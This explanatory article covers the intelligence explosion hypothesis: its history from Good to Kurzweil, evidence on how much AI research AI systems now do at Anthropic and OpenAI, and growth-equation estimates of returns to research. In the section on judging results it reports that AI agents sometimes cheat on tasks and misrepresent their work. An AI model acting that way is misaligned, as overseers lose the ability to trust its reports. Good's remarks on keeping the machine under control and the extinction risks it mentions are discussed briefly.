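# The intelligence explosion: how self-improving AI could transform the world quickly

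## What the intelligence explosion scenario says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do AI research well enough to build better AI systems, which then build even better ones, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The statistician Irving John Good described the idea in 1959 and was calling it an "intelligence explosion" by 1965. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Many writers on the subject expect superintelligent systems to then advance science so fast that people stop dying of old age and material want disappears.

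In an illustrative version of the scenario, an AI company has a system that can do all the work of its research staff, from thinking up ways to improve AI to testing them and deciding from the results what to try next. The company runs a hundred thousand copies, day and night. In a few months, they make discoveries that would have taken the human staff several years, and the company uses these to build a new system that is better at research. The new system takes over the work, and each successor arrives sooner than the last. Eventually the systems surpass every human expert, in medicine and engineering as well as in computing, and their owners use them on other problems. This leads to factories that need no workers and treatments that repair the damage of ageing.

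The story rests on five claims:

1. AI comes to do AI research as well as people do.
2. It builds AI that is better at AI research, and the process repeats.
3. Past some threshold, the gains from each round outrun the rising difficulty of finding further gains, so progress speeds up instead of petering out.
4. The resulting superintelligence speeds up science in general by a large factor.
5. Within years or months, faster science brings indefinite lifespans (lives with no limit set by ageing, though accidents, violence and some diseases can still end them) and post-scarcity (most goods and services at very low cost and with almost no human labour).

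The scenario needs all five claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give the whole scenario about a one in three chance. But the last two claims could still hold if the third is false. People might reach superintelligence slowly, by adding ever more researchers and chips, and the last two claims would then apply to a later and less sudden change.

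### How companies build a frontier model

The AI systems in this scenario are models, which are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or other data and produce a prediction or an answer. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which are set during training. In the first stage of training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the prediction better. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to write software, is called inference.

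An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure a computer can follow. AI researchers also use the word loosely for the whole method for building a model, including the model's internal layout and the rule for adjusting its numbers during training. Compute is computing power, which depends on how many chips are used, how fast they are, and how long they run.

Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts with ideas for changing the training recipe. Researchers test an idea by training a few small models with the change and a few without, then comparing them. Many ideas fail at this stage. The rest go through larger trials, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. The company then combines the changes that worked into one recipe, gathers the data, and commits a large share of its chips, often for months, to a single training run. After more training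 and testing, the company releases the model to customers. Its own researchers also use the model to work on the next one, and the intelligence explosion scenario depends on this feedback loop.

The self-improvement loop uses compute for experiments, the training run and inference. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model these uses separately, alongside data and human labour, because a shortage of any one of them might hold up the rest. They also separate compute from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. By their figures, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This means the compute needed halved about every nine months, not counting any gains from better chips.

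Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, puts the difference at 100 to 1,000 times, though the exact figure must depend on how long the model runs. A company with enough chips to train one automated researcher therefore has enough to run a great many copies of it afterwards.

### Good's argument and what he took for granted

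Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the scenario in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

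Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes the first of the five claims, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at AI research. The definition doesn't establish that anyone can build one. Good guessed that if engineers could make a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could "fairly probably" make an ultraintelligent one for double the money, but he gave no derivation. The second claim is also present, although Good didn't state the repetition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the reader has to supply the step in which the second machine designs a third, and the third a fourth.

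Good never states the third claim, and he writes "unquestionably" instead of arguing for it. Suppose that the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second manages a 5% improvement, the third 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. So "each can build a better one" does not imply an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues single out this sentence of Good's and give two ways it could fail. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may stall because it needs an input that the machines cannot supply. The modern debate centres on this gap, and most of the mathematics in the field is an attempt to work out when the gains would stay large enough for an explosion.

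Good's 1965 paper discusses the benefits to humanity only briefly, and in rather odd terms. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He chose so high a figure because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he did not promise individuals longer lives.

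He added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is peculiar because people would have to rely on the machine to explain how to control it, and a machine that was not already docile would have no reason to do so.

### Where long life and abundance came in

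Good had made larger claims in an earlier research lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a $100 million machine that could set about designing a better one. After the "explosion", machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this could end in "Utopia" or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

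Three years later, Good (1962) added medicine to the scenario. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* describes machines working on the hardest problems of science, with medicine making "giant strides every month". Good expected this success to cause overpopulation, because disease would be gone, and unemployment, because the machines would have designed efficient robots. The essay outlines much of the scenario in a few pages, but it mentions only the elimination of disease, not an end to ageing or unlimited lifespans. An editor of the volume added a note at the end that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but critics of the fourth claim still raise the same doubt in other forms.

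The promise of immortality entered the argument later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written by a mathematician and science-fiction writer for a NASA symposium, is mostly a warning. Vinge wrote that the time after superhuman intelligence could be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities. He brought up immortality only when imagining that all his wishes came true, and even then he worried that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a tape loop more than a person. He also thought that powerful but unthinking hardware might bring something like a golden age without any superhuman intelligence.

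They were still separate in 1996, when Yudkowsky (1996), a young enthusiast who later became a leading writer on AI risk, wrote *Nanotechnology*, an open letter objecting to an interview in *Fortune* magazine. The interviewee had praised nanotechnology, the hoped-for craft of building things at the scale of molecules, because it would make death unnecessary and do away with manufacturing as people knew it. Yudkowsky replied that this "materialist Utopia" was the lesser prospect, because machines would outthink people before nanotechnology became familiar. He argued that computing power doubles every 18 months, and that once computers do the research themselves, each doubling of their speed halves the wait for the next. The waits are then 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, which add up to 36 months, so computing power becomes infinite three years after computers match human researchers. The sum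 is correct, but it assumes the third claim, that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. He himself called the argument "totally implausible", half in jest. Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he counted "effective immortality" among the older and less imaginative dreams of the future that he had held before reading Vinge.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the scenario in the order that later accounts have kept. A superintelligence would do research better than any person and so speed up every other technology. It would soon develop molecular manufacturing, which had previously been a rival route to Utopia, and with it "elimination of aging and disease". It could abolish poverty and give people an "indefinite lifespan", either through molecular-scale medicine or by copying their minds into computers. Bostrom,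 a philosopher then at Oxford, made all of this depend on the machine having goals friendly to humanity. His phrase "days rather than years" has remained in use, but it refers to the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. For the step from superintelligence to the end of ageing, he wrote only that foreseeable technologies would come "speedily".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the promise part of the definition. In *Reinventing Humanity* (2006), he describes a world where people live as long as they choose, make almost any product on demand and have ended hunger and poverty, and says that the arrival of this world is, in essence, the Singularity. Company leaders now make a more guarded case. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists health and the relief of poverty among the main benefits of powerful AI, and describes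 his predictions as radical by any standard except that of "sci-fi 'singularity' visions".

### Conflicting senses of the main terms

Much of the disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion has begun is about what words mean. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that people use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three senses. The researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use it for any feedback from AI into AI development. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or only for AI development that involves no people. Recursive self-improvement is already happening in the first sense but not in the last.

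The Alignment Forum's entry on *Recursive Self-Improvement* reflects an older usage, which distinguishes a system that improves itself, and so makes steady progress, from one that improves its ability to make improvements, so that each step yields more than the one before. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, adopt a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that makes the same distinction, and judge that no system in use has convincingly achieved the second kind of improvement. Ord instead defines the term as widely as he can, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work, where an AI builds a wholly new system instead of altering itself, or where the gains soon fizzle out. This broad definition is useful because people can agree that the process exists and then argue about how strong it is.

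The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies just as much. Good did not specify a speed. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in a 2023 survey, machine-learning researchers were asked about technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which Ord doubts anyone in the field literally expects. Cunningham and colleagues focus mostly on a weaker condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Holding these fixed matters because a company can also speed up progress by buying more chips, but only while it has the money to keep buying them.

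The term "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous about what grows. Ord observes that many recent models track the efficiency of AI, meaning how many equally able AI workers the same chips can run. He calls this kind of growth an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. It would give a company more AI researchers, but not cleverer ones. These models may understate what would happen, since the AI could also work on its own intelligence.

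"Singularity" is the most muddled term. Vinge meant the point past which existing models of the future stop working. Bostrom used "singularity hypothesis" for the idea that superintelligence would emerge suddenly, and Kurzweil used "singularity" for a way of life. Yudkowsky eventually told readers to forget the word and went back to Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion". The only meaning worth keeping is the exact one from mathematics, a point where a quantity becomes infinite.

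| Term | Sense from here on |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build better ones still, with or without people in the loop |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing hardware |
| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less |
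| Finite-time singularity | A point in a mathematical model where a quantity reaches infinity at a definite date; a sign that the model must fail before then |

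## How much of AI research is now done by AI

By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and run many of the experiments. People still choose most of the research directions and decide which results to trust. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which study their own staff and often use their own models to grade the work. Outsiders cannot rerun most of these measurements, so it matters how each company made them.

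AI research involves four kinds of work: engineering (writing and maintaining the software), running experiments, choosing what to try, and judging the results. AI does the most in engineering and running experiments, which are also the easiest to measure because a program either runs or doesn't.

### Engineering

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's software. The share was only a few percent until February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs.

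Those figures show who wrote the code, not how good it was, so Anthropic also has a Claude model grade its engineers' Claude Code sessions. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text and access to the machines, and it traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

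OpenAI published lower and more detailed figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The figures cover agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, which could bias the comparison either way. Researchers might assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the gain, or they might learn which jobs agents do well and stop assigning the rest, which would exaggerate it.

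Success rates also vary widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Many successes still require human help. In September, the earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

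### Running experiments

A researcher running an experiment writes the code, launches it, fixes what breaks and measures the outcome. Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of this job. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

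This test suits machines unusually well, because the goal is a single number and little is lost when an attempt fails. The result doesn't mean that Claude could make a frontier training run 52 times faster, since expert engineers have already spent years removing waste from such runs.

In a study published the same month, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on the more open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The study scored methods by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 75% would recover three quarters of the gap.

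Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. Human ideas often fail at that step too, but the failure means the 97% measures success at the exercise more than progress on the underlying problem. The agents also worked about ten times as long, since two people put in perhaps 80 hours in a week.

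OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments too. The number per experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the increase isn't due to the agents alone.

### Choosing what to try

Choices of research direction are hard to score because nobody finds out how the rejected options would have gone. Anthropic found a partial solution for small decisions. It searched records of researchers working with Claude in early 2026 and picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. It chose the step from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51%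 of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

Since Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, the 64% figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases, chance could shift each percentage by eight or nine points.

AI has also had some success at judging whole research ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI was, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Predicting whether an idea will work is a narrower skill than deciding whether it is worth pursuing.

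AI has done worse in tests of longer and less defined work. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that agents his group tested on open-ended research showed limitations in creativity and judgement, though he thinks new models could soon overcome them. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning.

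Anthropic argues that this weakness may not matter much, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that's right, AI could speed up research a great deal even while people made all the choices, because each person would direct far more work. But if progress is already limited by a shortage of good ideas, running more experiments will mostly mean testing more mediocre ones.

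### Judging results

The evidence is thinnest on whether AI can judge results. In engineering, Anthropic has Claude review every proposed change to its software. When the company applied this review to old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past people and caused incidents on its website.

Research results are harder to check, partly because agents don't always report them honestly. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Researchers who can't trust an agent's account of its experiment have to check it, which uses up part of the time the agent saved. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. OpenAI says that people still judge which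 ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### The share of work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated what share of its research and development (R&D) Claude leads, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude rated it on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

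By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached level 5.

The rise is very steep, and a change in how Claude grades itself probably doesn't explain all of it. But the exact figure deserves little weight, because Claude both gathered the evidence and rated it. Narayanan raises a deeper objection. He expects companies to be able to give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, leaving people with the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. A list of tasks omits most of that work, so the index could approach 100% while the whole process still depended on people.

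### Why output grows faster than productivity

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

When AI makes code easier to produce, people ask for code they would previously have done without. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to the problem for that long, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of work.

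The other reason is that research includes work other than coding. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and each project needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work. If coding became instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this kind of reasoning to the eightfold figure. If the other work took as long as before and each project needed the same amount of code, code output could at most have doubled too. An eightfold rise must therefore mean that the other work also got faster, that engineers now use more code per project, or both. Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

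The same gap appears outside AI companies. Narayanan notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship software only moderately faster, and that it is still unclear whether their users are better off.

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids the problem of counting code, but people are poor judges of this. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's past research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

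It is also unclear how much a fourfold productivity gain would speed up AI progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace would require a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), finds this hard to believe and guesses that making staff about five times faster would be enough. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace by the spring. Yet in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company still did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

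### Whether AI progress has sped up

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The time it takes for the horizon to double has fallen from about seven months to about four.

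METR's time horizon estimates have become less reliable as the horizons have grown, because few of its tasks are long enough to test the best models. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that this kind of measurement keeps getting harder.

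The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. Epoch AI found that the top score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them by rewarding correct solutions. The speedup therefore probably came from this new training method rather than from AI doing research.

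The best evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details the resulting estimates.

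| Measure | Periods compared | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score, all developers (Epoch AI) | Before and after April 2024 | About 1.9 times |
| METR time horizon (Epoch AI) | Before and after October 2024 | About 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI (METR) | March 2024 to October 2025, and since | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other developers' models included (METR) | March 2024 to October 2025, and since | 1.4 times |

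METR's starting period falls almost entirely after the speed-up of April 2024, so the new acceleration seems to add to the earlier one. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

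These estimates are fragile. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's index grew 1.86 times faster than before when Anthropic dated the change from Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times faster when it dated the change from Opus 4.6. A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside it, so gaining points twice as fast means twice the progress only if each new point represents as much progress as earlier ones. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

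### Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that high figures for AI use translate into much smaller gains in progress. Companies also need exponentially more resources to keep the same pace, because the remaining improvements get harder to find. AI could therefore do a growing share of the research while the pace of progress stayed the same. As of September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

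In November, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time-horizon forecasts based on METR's data with results from inside OpenAI and Google, requiring 80% success. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave the best models of early September a horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9, which made the extrapolated horizon 133 and 177 times as long. When he compared comparable models, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold.

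The contrast is striking, but an 80% horizon is hard to measure reliably in a real workplace. If more than one in five requests fail because they are vague or impossible, even a very capable model can't reach 80% success at any task length, and its measured horizon falls to almost nothing. OpenAI's own results hint at something like this. Success falls only from 46% to 35% when tasks double in length, so much of the failure must have another cause. Naam is still right that a 26-hour horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean a researcher can hand over 26 hours of work and expect to get it back finished.

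Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the new data. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she says she thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses this threshold when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR itself, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

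METR's study is good evidence that AI progress has accelerated, at least at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against Naam's main claim, because a company can double its pace once, while its stock of chips keeps growing, and still have a loop too weak to keep accelerating without more chips. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, and Naam argues that it won't. Even Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, say that the gains from automation are not yet enough to start one, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

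## How better AI could speed up its own improvement

METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but the company was also adding chips. Whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed number of chips depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes AI better at research but leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Economists already had an equation for this rising difficulty in human research. Applied to AI, it reduces the question to one number, and current estimates of that number fall on both sides of the threshold for continued acceleration.

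### From better software to more researchers

A company can improve its AI with better chips or better software. New chips take years because someone has to design them, build the factories and install them. A software improvement, such as a better training method, can be used almost at once on chips the company already owns. For this reason, Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, which better algorithms, data and code would drive without new chips.

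Suppose AI does all of a company's research and finds a way to halve the compute needed to run each AI researcher. The company can then run twice as many. If the AI instead finds a way to train a more capable model with the same compute, the company gets better researchers. Either way, the company has more research capacity, which it uses to look for the next improvement.

Older technologies have loops like this too. For example, engineers use computers to design better computer chips, but they still do much of the work themselves, and a faster chip doesn't produce more engineers. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research.

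The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the amount of text that a company's models can generate. Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. OpenAI has enough chips for inference to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the estimate treats 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day:

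10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

The number of tokens in a day's work could easily be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

This estimate mainly assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computing power as today's systems. If it needed 100 times as much, the same chips would support the equivalent of only 200,000 researchers, still far more than any AI company has. The estimate also assigns all of OpenAI's inference chips to research, leaving none for customers. And it includes work that fails, since a model can use 500,000 tokens on a task without completing it.

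This workforce would also grow. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after eight months to just over two years. Better chips account for part of the fall in price, so the workforce would grow more slowly on a fixed stock of chips.

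### The growth equation

To work out whether a growing workforce would make progress accelerate, Chan and colleagues use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. E is effective research labour, the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for how good they are. λ (lambda) and β (beta) are constants that must be estimated from data.

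The constant λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them will try the same ideas or get in one another's way, so λ should be lower. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes effect".

The constant β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". Its role is easier to see in the percentage growth rate of A, which comes from dividing both sides of the equation by A:

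growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the software's percentage rate of improvement will have halved by the time the software is twice as good. AI researchers have already made some gains that are possible only once. Examples in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, include removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

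There is good evidence from other industries that ideas get harder to find. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because better AI software adds to the number of AI researchers, whereas a better variety of wheat doesn't add to the number of plant breeders.

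That link is the next step in the argument. Once AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues assume that effective research labour is proportional to software quality:

E = kA

The constant k depends on how many chips the company has. The assumption holds exactly if A measures how efficiently the company can run its AI, since halving the computing power each AI researcher needs doubles the number the company can run. The assumption is less certain if A measures how efficiently the company can train a model of a given ability. Doubling A then produces a more capable model, and the equation treats this as equivalent to having exactly twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable".

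Putting kA in place of E gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since k^λ is fixed, whether progress accelerates depends only on the exponent λ − β. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. This is usually expressed as r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, with progress accelerating when r is above 1.

r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times better, which gives the company four times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of research takes less time. If r is below 1, doubling the research less than doubles the number of AI researchers, and each further doubling takes longer.

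### Three values of r

The table below applies the equation to three values of β. In each case, λ is 1, so no effort is duplicated, and the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months.

| | β = 1.5, r = 0.67 | β = 1, r = 1 | β = 0.5, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
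| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 135 months | 60 months | 34 months |

When r is 2, the waiting times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months. This is a finite-time singularity, which no real process can reach. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI will run into computational and physical limits. Yudkowsky's sum of 18, 9 and 4.5 months is the same calculation with λ at 1 and β at 0, which means ideas never get harder to find.

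When r is below 1, the acceleration can't sustain itself. The software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. There could still be a large burst of progress at the beginning. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5, and automation multiplies a company's research workforce by a thousand overnight. Progress is then 32 times as fast at first and slows from there. If the software had previously doubled in quality every year, the equation gives ten more doublings, a decade of progress at the old rate, in just under three years.

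Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent of A in dA/dt = kA^r, which is 1 + λ − β in the notation used here. Progress accelerates when either quantity is above 1, and both always cross that threshold together, but they measure the strength of the acceleration differently. In the last column of the table, r as defined here is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

### Estimates of r

No company has fully automated AI research, so researchers have to infer r from the past, when people did the work. They use periods when software improved at a steady percentage rate while the number of researchers grew. The extra researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The equation then implies that r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubled every year and research effort doubled every two years, r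 would be 2.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It measures research effort by the number of papers published in each field and takes the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Its central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

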